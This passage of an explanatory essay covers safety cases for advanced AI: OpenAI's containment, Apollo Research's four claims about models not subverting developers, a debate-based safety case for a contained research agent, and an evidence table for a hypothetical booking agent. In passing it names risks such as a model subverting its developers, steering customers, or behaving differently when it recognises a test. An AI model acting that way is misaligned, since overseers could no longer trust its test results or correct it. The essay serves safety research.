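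Most of these are precautions that would limit the damage if training went wrong. They don't establish that the model has learned the right goal, and they cover training but not deployment. The blogger thezvi thinks that even following all of them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if somebody prevented it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, and that it relies heavily on containment during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

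OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, assess four claims about its models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the claims are that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Listing the claims separately is useful because each could be false even if the others were true. For example, training might reward subversion that no test has yet elicited.

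Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, give a much more detailed argument, though for a hypothetical system. In their example, an AI company uses a somewhat superhuman agent to do research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the data centre. To train the agent to be honest, the company has two AI systems debate whether an answer is right and rewards them according to a judge's decision. The judge is a program that simulates human judgement.

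The argument depends on four claims: that training has taught the systems to play the debate game about as well as possible, that systems that play this well make mistakes in at most a small share of cases, that continued training keeps that share small during use, and that the setting can tolerate that many mistakes. Under each claim, Buhl and colleagues list narrower claims, the evidence for them, and "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not be enough.

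The second claim uses an ideal component, an enormous computation that would consider every possible argument and counterargument and consult the simulated judge about each. Nobody could run it, so the debate has to approximate it. The case therefore needs a claim that small errors in the approximation won't change the result. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to support this claim, so they leave its evidence box blank. They don't think anyone can make a strong safety argument from the sketch yet, but researchers can see from the blank box what evidence is missing.

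### One line of a safety case

The claim closest to "the evidence model is correct" concerns the judge. Buhl and colleagues split it into two parts: the systematic error in human judgements must be small enough, and the simulation must stay close enough to human judgement. To support the first part, researchers could run trial debates in fields like mathematics, where they can look up the right answer. This argument could still fail because people may judge worse in other fields, they may have unnoticed biases, and nobody knows how small the error has to be.

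Their sketch avoids the hardest part of value learning, because it excludes research questions that involve value judgements. A value learner's safety case can't do that. Suppose a travel company wants to let Rob make small bookings without asking. "Rob's evidence model is correct" is too vague to test, so the company replaces it with a claim about results: of the bookings Rob makes without asking, customers would on reflection reject fewer than 1%. It could support the claim like this:

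| What the company needs to show | Evidence that could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rob's candidates cover what customers want | Interviews, and a search for complaints that no candidate explains | Some wishes may never have come up |
| Rob's model predicts how customers behave | Predictions about new customers, including tired and hurried ones | A wrong account of their mistakes may predict equally well |
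| Rob separates wishes from mistakes correctly | A random sample of customers who get the relevant facts and a week to think before judging Rob's bookings | Another way of reflecting might change their answers |
| Rob doesn't steer customers towards wishes that are easier to satisfy | A trial that assigns customers at random to Rob or to booking for themselves, then compares what they want | The influence may be too slow for the trial to detect |
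| Rob uses this model when it chooses | Tests that change one piece of evidence and check whether Rob's choice changes as it should | Rob may behave differently when it recognises a test |

The third row provides the most direct evidence for the company's claim. If a random sample of 299 customers finds nothing to reject, the company can be 95% confident that the true rejection rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, the company would need about three million such judgements. Either result covers only bookings like those in the sample, so the company would need a new sample if Rob started arranging house moves.

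This may be enough for hotel rooms, because the company can refund a customer who dislikes the room and so can tolerate some errors. The third row still contains a normative assumption, that a week's thought with the relevant facts is adequate reflection. Writing it down lets customers and regulators object to it, but the test can't show that it is right.

The method becomes much weaker when Rob's decisions are irreversible or too complicated for people to judge after a week. If a decision is irreversible, a single error may be unacceptable. If it is too complicated, the company could use debate to help its customers judge it, but would then need evidence that the debate led them to what they would endorse on reflection. Testing debate on mathematics problems can't provide that evidence, because nobody can look up what the customers would endorse.
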